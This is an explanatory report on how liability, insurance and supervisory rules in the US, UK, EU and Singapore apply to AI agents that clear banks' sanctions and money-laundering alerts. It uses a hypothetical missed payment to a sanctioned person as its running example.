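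The two cases suggest the kind of penalty matters. A strict liability penalty for the Volkonin payment resembles the driver's fine, provided the bank chose and tested its agent carefully. An FCA fine for inadequate controls is much more like Safeway's, because it rests on a finding that the bank itself failed to take reasonable care. English courts have weighed such claims more flexibly since 2016, and US law varies by state, so neither result is certain. A bank may also give up the claim when it settles. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, usually makes firms promise not to seek reimbursement of a penalty from an insurer or anyone else.

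The same objection applies to insurance. The FCA forbids firms to insure against its fines, and a bank may not pay a fine that the FCA imposes on one of its managers. In the United States, FDIC rules stop banks from buying insurance that covers civil penalties against their directors and officers. Insurance can still pay for lawyers, and sometimes for compensation. In 2021 New York's highest court held that $140 million that the investment bank Bear Stearns paid in an SEC settlement was not a "penalty" under its insurance policy, because it represented clients' gains from improper trading. So a bank whose agent failed might be able to insure the cost of the investigation and of any shareholder lawsuits, but probably not the $6 million.

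Insurers are also becoming more careful about AI. According to the American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, insurers have been able since January 2026 to exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so exclusions in professional liability and directors' policies would matter much more to a bank. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad exclusion for those two types of policy in 2025.

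The column also cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that found US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The starting number must have been small, because most people hadn't used a chatbot in 2021. The increase helps explain why insurers are nervous, but it doesn't measure how often compliance agents fail, because a bank's fine for a missed payment isn't a lawsuit about generative AI.

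A few insurers now sell policies for AI that performs worse than expected. Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering one in 2025. An insurer pricing such a policy for an alert-clearing agent would have to know how many true matches the agent misses. A bank that has never measured this would have trouble buying the cover, or would pay a much higher premium because the insurer is uncertain of the risk.

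### Should vendors pay more?

The best reason to make vendors pay is that a vendor can repair a fault once for all its customers, while ten banks that share a faulty agent would each have to discover the problem separately. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. But the vendor in the example has only $3.5 million at stake, so it has no financial reason to spend $5 million on tests that would save its customers $56 million, unless they agree to pay for the tests or it fears losing their business.

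Banks also have limited control over the AI systems they buy. According to Clifford Chance, the supplier largely controls whether an agent behaves properly within the permissions the customer sets, but the customer bears the consequences if the agent breaks the law, which the firm calls a contradiction.

But the bank decides what the agent is for. It chose the matching threshold, gave the agent authority to release payments, and knows which countries its customers come from. An agent that works well at a bank in Ohio may fail at a bank with many Russian-speaking customers, and the vendor may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with. Much of what Bank of America paid OFAC was for its slowness after it discovered the problem, which its vendors could hardly have prevented.

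Making vendors fully liable would also be expensive. If a vendor expected each customer to have one $6 million failure every ten years, it would need to charge an extra $600,000 a year, which would raise the fee in the example from $400,000 to $1 million. The vendor might instead set the agent to escalate almost everything, but then the bank would need its analysts back. A bank that could pass every penalty to its vendor would have less reason to test the agent.

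Dividing the loss by cause seems fairer. The vendor should pay for what only it controls, such as an unannounced model change or an update missing from a watchlist file, like the one that left Bank of America's list out of date for five weeks. The bank should pay for choosing a bad threshold or giving the agent more authority than its tests justified.

Some losses will have both causes. In the example, the vendor changed the model without notice, so it is responsible for the original fault. But suppose a weekly test with made-up payments would have exposed the fault after the first 10 of the 120 real payments. The bank has a strong claim for the $500,000 in penalties on those 10. The other $5.5 million built up because the vendor gave no warning and the bank didn't check, so the bank would struggle to persuade a court that the vendor should pay all of it.

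## Do US bank supervisors' rules on models cover AI agents?

No US rule required the bank in that example to test its agent every week. But from 2011 until April 2026, supervisors had detailed guidance on how banks should test the models they rely on, and a bank could have applied much of it to an AI agent. Supervisors then replaced it with looser guidance that leaves out generative and agentic AI. The bank still has to obey the law and operate prudently, but nobody has told it how much testing an alert-clearing agent needs.

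### What the 2011 guidance asked for

Model risk management is the practice of testing, approving, monitoring and independently challenging the quantitative models a bank relies on. The main US text on it was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued jointly and the FDIC adopted in 2017. The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates", such as the chance that a borrower will default.

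The guidance described harm from models that contain errors and produce inaccurate output, and from sound models that people use for the wrong job. For example, an AI agent that treats every new address as proof of a different person contains an error. An agent that handles names in Latin letters well may be sound, but a bank misuses it by giving it names in Devanagari without first testing it on them.

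Developers first had to write down the model's purpose, base the model on a defensible theory, check the quality of the data, test the model and document its limits. People who had not built or used the model, and had no stake in the result, then validated it. They examined whether the design made sense and monitored whether the model still suited the bank's products and customers. They also compared its output with what actually happened, which the guidance called outcomes analysis.

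Suppose a statistical model predicts that 1% of the alerts it rates as low risk are suspicious. Analysts investigate 1,000 of these alerts and find that 30, or 3%, are suspicious. If the bank's limit was 2%, the guidance called for adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

The principle underlying all this was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator who understands language models but whose bonus depends on the agent's launch date has the wrong incentive. A validator with a fixed salary may still lack influence if the chief executive has already announced the launch date.

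Under the earlier guidance, banks were to review every model at least once a year, including those they had bought. If they lacked the data to validate a model properly, they were to tell senior management about the model's limits and consider restricting its use. None of this was legally binding. But Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the earlier guidance tied various provisions to "supervisory expectations", so banks couldn't be sure what would happen if they ignored it.

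### How it applied to money-laundering systems

Outcomes analysis works well for loans because the bank eventually learns who repaid. It is much harder for money laundering because the bank often never learns whether a customer it reported was a criminal. The supervisors acknowledged this difficulty in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), which explained how the 2011 guidance related to Bank Secrecy Act compliance systems.

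The statement let each bank decide whether a system was a model. A simple tool that flags every cash transaction above a set amount probably wasn't one. The supervisors considered it prudent for banks to review the thresholds in automated monitoring systems periodically and to have someone independent validate whether the systems detected suspicious activity. They also accepted that a bank might choose to have more false alarms so that it missed less suspicious activity, and that it might need to change a model quickly when criminals changed their methods. It could then make minor changes without revalidating the whole model.

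Two other points in the statement would have suited AI agents. Validators needed an appropriate level of independence even when a bank outsourced several functions to the same company, so a bank would have had reason to worry if the vendor that supplied its agent also tested it. The supervisors also thought it important for a bank to have a plan in case a vendor's model became unavailable or unreliable, and a bank that had dismissed its analysts would have found it hard to write one.

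Neither the statement nor the guidance it explained was binding. But the law requires a bank to have a reasonably designed programme, and a commentary on Mondaq warned that a regulator "could easily determine" that an untested monitoring system falls short of that standard. A bank could therefore break the law by skipping the testing that the guidance described.

### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three supervisors withdrew both documents. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists two others that were withdrawn, the OCC's handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC announced it to the banks it supervises in *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13.

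The new definition of a model covers only "complex" quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that is not based on such theory. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI remain covered.

The supervisors expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no timetable for reviews and no longer gives boards specific tasks, such as approving the model policy every year. Sullivan & Cromwell also point out that it doesn't explicitly require contingency plans for vendors' models. Above all, the supervisors state that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

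The new guidance keeps much of the older approach for the models it still covers. Validation should generally come before a model's first use, and the people who challenge a model still need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The new guidance is also clearer about which models need the most attention. A model's importance depends on its purpose and on how much the bank's decisions rely on it, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier than others. An agent that clears sanctions alerts would rank near the top by this measure, but the footnote excludes it from the guidance.

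The agent might have fallen outside the 2011 definition too. That definition accepted qualitative inputs, such as the text of an invoice, only if the output was quantitative, and a decision to close an alert isn't a quantity. But the supervisors said then that qualitative approaches outside the definition "should also be subject to a rigorous control process". In 2026 they left it to each bank's own practices to determine "appropriate governance and controls". The 2026 exclusion may therefore matter less than the weaker instruction for excluded tools.

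### Testing the definition on three screening tools

A bank might use three tools in a row to screen payments. A name matcher raises alerts, a statistical scorer ranks them, and an agent built on a language model closes the ones it classifies as false.

| Tool | What it produces | Under the 2011 definition | Under the 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher that counts letter changes | A similarity score, such as 87% | Arguable | Out |
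| Statistical alert scorer | An estimated chance that the alert is suspicious, such as 3% | In | In |
| Language-model agent | A decision to close or escalate, with reasons | Arguable | Out |

The matcher produces a number, but it does so only by counting letters and dividing, and it otherwise relies on a fixed rule. The 2011 definition might have covered this because it included methods based on "mathematical" theories, but the supervisors dropped that word in 2026. A more elaborate matcher might still count as a model. For example, one that used data on how common each surname is to give extra weight to a match on a rare surname would rest on a statistical theory.

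The scorer is the clearest example of a model. It learns from past alerts to estimate a probability, so the bank can compare its estimates with what investigators find. It still counts as a model if it uses machine learning, provided it is neither generative nor agentic.

The footnote excludes the agent whatever it produces, even quantitative estimates whose accuracy the bank could test. For example, the bank might tell the agent to add a confidence figure to each decision, and the agent might write that there was a 96% chance that Andrey Volkanin and Andrei Volkonin were different men.

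The supervisors didn't define "agentic" in the guidance, so the boundary between the scorer and the agent is uncertain. Suppose the bank connects the scorer to its payment system, so that any alert scoring below 3% closes automatically and the payment goes out. The calculation hasn't changed, but the software now acts on its own estimates. If that makes it agentic, the guidance no longer covers the scorer because the bank gave it more power. A sensible supervisor would probably reject that reading, since the estimate is as easy to validate as before.

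The guidance may therefore leave out the tools that miss people. In Huyut's test, the fuzzy name search paired with any one of the language models missed about 100 of the 1,200 listed people. The search was probably simple enough to fall outside the 2026 definition of a model, and the language models certainly would. A bank with the same set-up could miss as many people even if nothing the supervisors define as a model made an error.

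### What the law still requires

The law still applies to AI agents despite the exclusion. Supervisors can still act on any violation of law or "unsafe or unsound" practice that results from poor management of model risk. Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative and agentic tools remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance. The Bank Secrecy Act's requirements for internal controls and independent testing also apply, whatever the bank calls its software.

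The OCC issued an order against Community Federal a week after it withdrew the old guidance. In the order, it faulted the system that closed the bank's alerts, without having to decide whether that system was a model.

The other basis for action, an unsafe or unsound practice, has become narrower. Courts and supervisors used to interpret this loose term case by case. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC defined it in a binding rule, which took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve didn't join them but adopted comparable standards through guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) reports.

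Under the definition in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice counts only if it departs from what the banking industry generally accepts as prudent. The practice must also have materially harmed the bank's finances or, if it continues, be likely to do so or to put the federal deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss.

An untested agent may pass the financial test simply because the bank is large. The 120 missed payments in the vendor example led to a penalty of $6 million, which is 0.06% of annual profit for a bank that earns $10 billion a year and 30% for one that earns $20 million. The rule partly corrects for this by lowering the threshold for material harm as a bank's size, complexity and other risk factors increase, and by letting examiners look at a single business line. But to find material harm at the larger bank, an examiner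 would probably still have to expect a penalty on the scale of Bank of America's.

The examiner also has to show that the harm is likely, not "merely possible". This is difficult if the bank has never measured what its agent misses, because the examiner needs that measurement as evidence. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), which contains the full rule and the reasons for it, reports that some commenters made a similar objection. They argued that supervisors who can step in only once harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it. The agencies replied that the word "likely" strikes the right balance, and that a serious weakness in a bank's technology could sometimes meet the test before it caused a loss.

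Examiners can raise a concern earlier by issuing a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism sent to the bank's board that the bank must correct. To issue one, they need only reasonably expect material financial harm or find an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law. The agencies intend to use it only for substantive violations, including those that are systemic or form a pattern. A breach of the supervisors' own money-laundering programme rules would presumably count as banking-related. Because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes, its failures would often form a pattern.

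If an examiner finds that nobody tests the agent but can't show a violation or likely harm, the examiner can only make a "supervisory observation". This is informal advice that the bank can decide how to handle and doesn't have to show to its board. The observation might have been the directors' only warning, and under Delaware law they usually aren't liable for failing to act on a red flag they didn't know about.

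The rule treats a compliance officer differently from her bank. The agencies had proposed to apply the new definition to individuals too, but dropped the idea because one person's misconduct would rarely do material harm to a large bank. Under the proposal, an employee could have misbehaved at a large bank without consequence and then moved to a smaller one. Individuals therefore remain under the older approach, which some courts base on a 1966 statement by John Horne, a federal regulator, who considered the "possible consequences" of imprudent conduct rather than the likely ones. In theory, an officer who approved an untested agent at a very large bank could have engaged in an unsafe practice even though the bank had not.

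Under OCC guidelines, the largest national banks should also have a formal written framework for governing risk across the three lines of defence (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The OCC has proposed changes to those guidelines. Such a framework would cover an agent that clears alerts, but mainly by requiring the bank to decide who is in charge of the risk.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework that tells examiners what to consider when a bank uses AI. The OCC prepared it with help from AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it. "Super intelligence" is a recent executive order's term for AI, and here it covers ordinary chatbots as well as anything more powerful. The supervisors' April guidance still applies to other kinds of AI, so the framework is mainly about the generative and agentic systems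 that guidance left out.

It groups 16 components under six headings, which the OCC calls pillars. For the agent in the Volkonin case, they might lead an examiner to look at the following.

| Pillar | What an examiner might look at |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the bank has written down which alerts the agent may close and which records it may read |
| Risk | What happens if the agent releases a payment to someone on the sanctions list |
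| Control | What stops the agent from closing alerts it has no authority to close |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent, and which executive answers for it |
| Resilience | How quickly the bank can switch the agent off, and who would clear the alerts then |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work |

The framework's most useful suggestion is to rank a system's risk by the consequences of a failure, the "transfer of agency" (how much the bank lets the system decide or do) and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

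This approach handles the scorer better than the April guidance does. Letting the scorer release payments transfers more agency to it, so its risk rises even though the calculation is the same. A language model that summarises the Volkonin file for an analyst would rank as lower risk than the same model with authority to release the payment. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility among the other factors. A bank can reopen an alert more easily than it can recover money it has sent abroad.

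The OCC says that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations and may help the bank meet them. It also warns that AI's complexity, opacity and speed can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach. It therefore suggests that a bank consider compliance at every stage, from buying the system to retiring it. This advice is sound but fairly general. It doesn't address the problem that a bank using an agent for compliance relies on it to detect breaches, even though the agent can make them harder to detect.

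The framework is more specific about accountability. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank's board and senior managers may name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, keep a complete inventory, and require approval at important stages. If the Volkonin agent had a named owner, that person would have to know about the provider's model changes, or would at least be responsible for asking about them. This resembles Britain's system of named senior managers, except that a US bank can decline to name anyone.

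Internal audit is listed under assurance, along with independent challenge, testing, documentation and vendor risk. This suits an AI agent because the compliance department that runs it is poorly placed to judge it. Under the April guidance, internal audit generally shouldn't repeat the validation of an ordinary model, but should check whether the validators were rigorous. For an agent, this means that someone outside the compliance team tests it on difficult names, and the auditors then ask who chose the names and what the bank did about the ones it missed.

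The framework also brings back some of the older principles in a milder form. Model risk management "may be instructive", with the frequency and independence of testing adapted to systems that change often or give different answers to the same question. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. A bank that followed this last suggestion would test its agent separately on unusual kinds of name, because an overall benchmark score can hide poor performance on them.

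But the OCC wrote the framework as a resource for examiners, and it sets no expectations for banks. Banks aren't expected to use it to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and they don't have to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

Banks will read the framework anyway, because their examiners have read it. An examiner may ask for the agent's owner, its permitted actions and its latest test results, so a compliance officer would be unwise to arrive without them. But the framework doesn't define which answers are good enough, so an examiner who hears that the bank tests its agent twice a year has no standard for deciding whether that is often enough.

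### What examiners may ask next

The framework applies only to institutions the OCC supervises. State supervisors gave their examiners a playbook on AI in September 2026, so examiners may ask a state-chartered bank different questions about the same agent.

An opinion columnist in American Banker expects examiners to ask, on grounds of safety and soundness, how a bank monitors and tests its generative and agentic AI, and what effective challenge it has in place. In the columnist's view, the April guidance lets banks choose their answers, but they still need to have some. The columnist also notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had an internal audit department, which is a good reason for an examiner to ask what a bank's challengers have actually changed.

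Banks may eventually get more definite guidance. In April the OCC announced that the supervisors planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, particularly for generative and agentic AI. A request for information only invites comments, so it sets no standard. The supervisors issued an earlier one on model risk with the money-laundering statement in 2021, and they didn't revise the guidance until five years later. A bank that deploys an agent this winter may not have official answers before its next examination.

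### Did the old rules suit AI agents?

The old guidance arguably suited AI agents badly. It was written for models whose developers could explain their theory and whose users could inspect their design. A bank that rents a language model can't do either very well. The guidance also assumed that models change slowly. If validation takes ten weeks and the provider releases a new version every eight, the validators will always be testing a version that the bank no longer uses. A bank that insisted on completing validation first might never deploy the agent, even if the agent missed fewer sanctioned people than the bank's analysts did.

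Banks had complained about delay for some time. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, told the government that supervisors interpreted and applied the guidance inconsistently, and that the resulting uncertainty made it harder to adopt AI efficiently. It wanted supervisors to evaluate banks uniformly and the same principles to cover financial firms that aren't banks, partly because it thought this would increase public trust in AI. It didn't ask the government to abolish the guidance, so its complaint is evidence against how supervisors used the guidance more than against the guidance's principles.

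The principles themselves apply to agents fairly easily. A bank can test an agent without understanding the language model's inner workings, by giving it 500 made-up payments to sanctioned people and counting how many it releases. The bank can repeat the test overnight whenever the provider changes the model, which removes most of the ten-week delay. Independent challenge is, if anything, more important for an agent than for a credit model, because an agent can write a persuasive explanation of a wrong decision. The supervisors could have dropped the annual reviews and the demands for theory but kept the requirement that someone independent measure the results.

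The stronger objection to the change is that it leaves no standard for judging a failure. A practice is unsafe only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, but few such standards can exist for a technology this new. The guidance that might have supplied them excludes agents, and the OCC's framework expressly sets no standard. When commenters asked the OCC and FDIC to list the accepted standards or create a safe harbour for banks that followed them, the agencies refused and left it to examiners' judgement. They also accepted that banks don't have to follow best practice.

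Some vagueness is reasonable. If the supervisors had fixed a list of required tests in April, providers might have made it obsolete by the autumn, and banks would have had a reason to stop testing once they passed. But a vague standard favours banks that don't test their agents over banks that do. A bank that never tested its agent can argue that it had no established duty to, while a bank that tested carefully and still missed Volkonin can't point to a standard it met. An examiner who already knows about the payment may easily think of another test the bank should have run.

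The exclusion therefore seems defensible only as a temporary measure. Supervisors could make it much less harmful by asking every bank that lets an agent close alerts for an independent, up-to-date estimate of how many true matches the agent misses. Banks could still decide which agent to buy or how to build one. The estimate would have revealed the fault in the vendor example if the bank had repeated it whenever the agent's behaviour changed, and it would give examiners a figure to compare between banks.

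Until then, a bank's safest course is probably to apply the main ideas of the withdrawn guidance voluntarily. The Bank Secrecy Act already requires independent testing of the programme, so much of this work is effectively mandatory for money-laundering alerts. For sanctions alerts, OFAC has never needed to decide whether the software that missed a name was a model, and it will consider evidence of this work when it sets a penalty.

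## Do UK, EU and Singapore rules require a human decision?

US supervisors haven't told banks whether a person has to look at an alert before an AI agent closes it. A bank with branches in London, Frankfurt and Singapore faces the same question under three more sets of rules. Suppose all three branches use the agent that released the Volkonin payment, and it closes alerts without an employee reading them.

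The UK, the EU and Singapore have no general ban on letting an AI system close alerts without a human decision. The UK and Singapore rely on broad duties to control risk, which a bank can meet without having a person read every alert. A new EU law will require human intervention in some automated decisions, but closing an alert about an existing customer's payment probably isn't one of them.

### Britain has no special rule for AI

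The FCA does "not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI" and relies on its existing rules. Its Mills Review didn't recommend AI-specific regulation either, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) lists the existing rules that matter most, including those on systems and controls, outsourcing and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working through a disruption). The FCA fined Metro Bank under a general duty of this kind, which required the bank to take reasonable care. A bank could do that with or without a person making each decision.

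British money-laundering law does require a person to decide at one stage. A bank must appoint a nominated officer, and when employees report a suspicion internally, this officer must consider it and decide whether there are grounds to tell the authorities. But the duty starts only when someone makes an internal report, and nobody makes one if the AI agent closes the alert.

The FCA's October examples of good and poor practice focus on consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The firm expects supervisors to scrutinize AI more closely and advises banks to compare each of their AI uses with the examples. The governance examples are probably the most useful for an alert-clearing agent.

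### What the FCA's statement on agents covers

The FCA's November 24 statement, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), mostly concerns personal AI agents, which act for consumers by doing things like paying bills or moving savings, but part of it also applies to a bank's internal controls. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs "in real time and in stress situations".

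For the Volkonin agent, a stress situation might be the day a government sanctions 300 people at once and the number of alerts triples. The words "in real time" also matter, because reviewing a monthly sample of closed alerts can't stop a payment. A bank would have trouble defending an agent that nobody could interrupt. But the FCA did not ask for a person to approve each closure.

The part of the statement about consumers affects controls indirectly. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by a customer's AI agent, and to work out how they would recognise such an agent and know what it is allowed to do. If a customer's agent sent the $40,000 to Volkonin and the bank's agent cleared the alert, neither the customer nor anyone at the bank would have looked at the payee. Monitoring software trained on payments made by people might also misclassify a customer whose agent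 makes 50 small payments overnight.

### When the vendor needs its own licence

The FCA also warned companies that calling themselves technology providers doesn't remove the need for authorisation. Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a company needs authorisation when its agent goes beyond giving information and takes actions such as moving money or arranging a loan.

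The vendor of an agent that releases held payments probably doesn't need a licence, even though the agent could be said to move money. The bank holds the customer's money and provides the payment service, and the vendor supplies a tool for one step of it. UK payments law generally exempts companies that give technical support to a payment service without ever holding the funds. The answer would be different if the vendor also offered the bank's customers an agent that started payments from their accounts.

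The warning is therefore unlikely to bring many compliance vendors under the FCA's direct supervision. If the agent fails, the FCA will still have to pursue the bank.

### The PRA's principles on model risk

Britain's nearest equivalent to the withdrawn US guidance is SS1/23, the PRA's supervisory statement on model risk, which took effect in May 2024. Under it, banks should keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk, have people who didn't build a model validate it, and restrict or correct models that perform badly. They should also make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

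The PRA defines a model more broadly than US supervisors do. A model must still be a quantitative method, but its output can be qualitative, so a decision to close an alert can count. Since a language model works by statistics, there is a good argument that SS1/23 covers the Volkonin agent, which the US guidance of April 2026 expressly excludes. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the relevant principles to complex rule-based methods that aren't models but materially affect business decisions. These could include the name matcher that raised the alert.

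SS1/23 would require someone independent to test the agent, but it doesn't require a person to approve what the agent does each day. It also applies only to banks that have the PRA's permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. These are mostly larger banks, so a small, fast-growing bank could rely on the same agent and not be covered.

### The EU's list of decisions that need a person

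The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation applies from July 10, 2027. Article 76(5), in the official text on EUR-Lex, allows a bank to adopt decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems. But it requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to take on, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.

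An occasional transaction is one outside any continuing relationship with the customer. The person who paid Volkonin had an account at the bank, so the payment was not an occasional transaction, and the agent could probably close the alert alone. If the same person had walked into a money-transfer shop with cash, a human would have had to decide whether to send the money. Paying Volkonin is equally dangerous in both cases, though perhaps the legislators thought a firm knows less about a stranger than about an account holder.

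The list could also apply when the agent closes an alert and lowers the customer's risk rating. The bank then checks the customer less often, so a person has to be involved. A lawyer could argue that closing any alert reduces the checks on a customer, because monitoring is one of those checks. Nearly every alert would then need a person, and the legislators would presumably have written that into the law if they had intended it.

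Article 76 doesn't define "meaningful", but it does give the intervention's purpose, which is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. To do that, a reviewer would need enough time to read the file and the power to change the result. An analyst who approves 600 decisions a day doesn't have enough time to read each file and, in practice, has little power to change the results.

The article also limits the software to data that the bank obtained under the Regulation's chapter on customer due diligence. Warnings that banks exchange through information-sharing partnerships come under a different chapter, so a strict reading would stop the agent from using another bank's warning about a payee, even though a human analyst could use it. The bank can share its own agent's findings only if the AI process had "adequate human oversight", which is more than the Regulation clearly requires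 for closing an alert.

### Limits on handing the work to a vendor

Under Article 18, a bank can outsource compliance tasks if it tells its supervisor first, but it remains fully liable for anything the provider does or fails to do. It must be able to show that it understands why the provider does what it does, and how. A bank that runs a purchased agent on its own systems may not be outsourcing, but one that sends its alerts to a vendor's service probably is. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority has until July 10, 2027 to issue guidelines on outsourcing. The Regulation starts to apply the same day, so banks may have to sign contracts before they see the guidelines.

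Some tasks have to stay with the bank, including deciding a customer's risk profile, approving the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions, and reporting suspicions to the authorities (unless a company in the same group and country does it). Closing alerts isn't one of them. But suppose the vendor installs a new version of the model, which treats a run of small transfers as normal when the old version escalated it. The vendor has arguably changed the criteria without the bank's approval. The bank would then have a stronger reason to insist on advance notice of new versions than it has under most vendors' terms.

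Under the Regulation's clearest requirement for cleared alerts, a bank that assesses whether something is suspicious must record the facts it considered and the result, even if it decides not to report. It must keep the record for five years after the customer relationship ends. A bank that let its agent close money-laundering alerts without saving the agent's reasons would therefore probably break the law, even if the closures were right.

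The Regulation requires a bank to assess employees' skills and integrity before they start compliance work, and to repeat the assessment regularly. It has no matching test for software. A bank that replaced 200 analysts with an agent would still need effective controls, but it would have no explicit duty to check the agent's competence to clear alerts.

### Sanctions alerts in the EU

The duty to freeze a sanctioned person's money comes from separate EU sanctions regulations, which usually protect people from liability if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking the rules. Under US law, OFAC can hold the bank liable regardless of what its agent wrote in its notes, although what the bank knew or had reason to know affects whether it pays a penalty and how large the penalty is. In the EU, the bank's liability itself could depend on whether a court finds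 that the old address in those notes gave the bank reasonable cause to suspect a breach.

EU law has removed most of the alerts for instant payments in euros. The money must arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time for an analyst to review an alert. Since January 2025, banks have had to check their own customers against the EU's sanctions lists at least once a day instead of checking both parties during each payment. If the $40,000 had been an instant euro payment between two EU banks, Volkonin's bank would have had to identify him, and the sender's bank would have had no alert under the EU list to close.

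### The AI Act mostly leaves these systems alone

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether people are creditworthy, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Sanctions screening and money-laundering monitoring aren't on the list.

The fraud exception matters only for a system that would otherwise be on the list. A lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover money laundering, which isn't fraud, but that alone wouldn't put the agent on the list. The bank would have a problem if it used the agent's conclusions about customers in its lending decisions, because the agent might then be helping to judge who is creditworthy.

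The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes, known as the omnibus, that would postpone them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that neither the Act nor the omnibus expressly addresses agentic AI. Reuters reported that the Act had created uncertainty about how agentic AI in finance would be treated. This uncertainty affects an agent that clears alerts less than one that approves loans, because clearing alerts isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

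### Data protection and the right to a human

The best-known European rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when another law authorises the decision. Article 76(5) of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation seems meant to authorise such decisions for money-laundering controls.

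A bank can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign off on the agent's recommendations. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. By the same logic, the agent's recommendation to block a payment could count as the decision if analysts almost always follow such recommendations.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's limits on automated decisions. Organisations can now let software make most kinds of significant decisions about people, provided they tell the people affected, let them contest the result and offer human intervention. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

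The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, wrote in January 2026 that AI agency doesn't remove "human, and therefore organisational, responsibility" for how an organisation uses personal data, according to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. The ICO added that organisations can still control what an AI agent may do and which information it can reach. In October, ICO official Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted by Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

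These statements settle who is responsible for the agent but not whether a person has to check its work. On October 8 the ICO asked for evidence on this in a document that covers automated decisions as one of six themes. Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the document isn't binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when enforcing the law. In mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on the subject as forthcoming.

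Even a strict code might do little about the Volkonin alert, because the customer and Volkonin both wanted the payment to go through and neither has any reason to ask a human to reconsider. The right to ask for human review helps an innocent man with a similar name whose money the bank has frozen.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its guidelines on AI risk on October 7, 2026. They apply to every financial institution and all forms of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and the parts on capability and on controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later.

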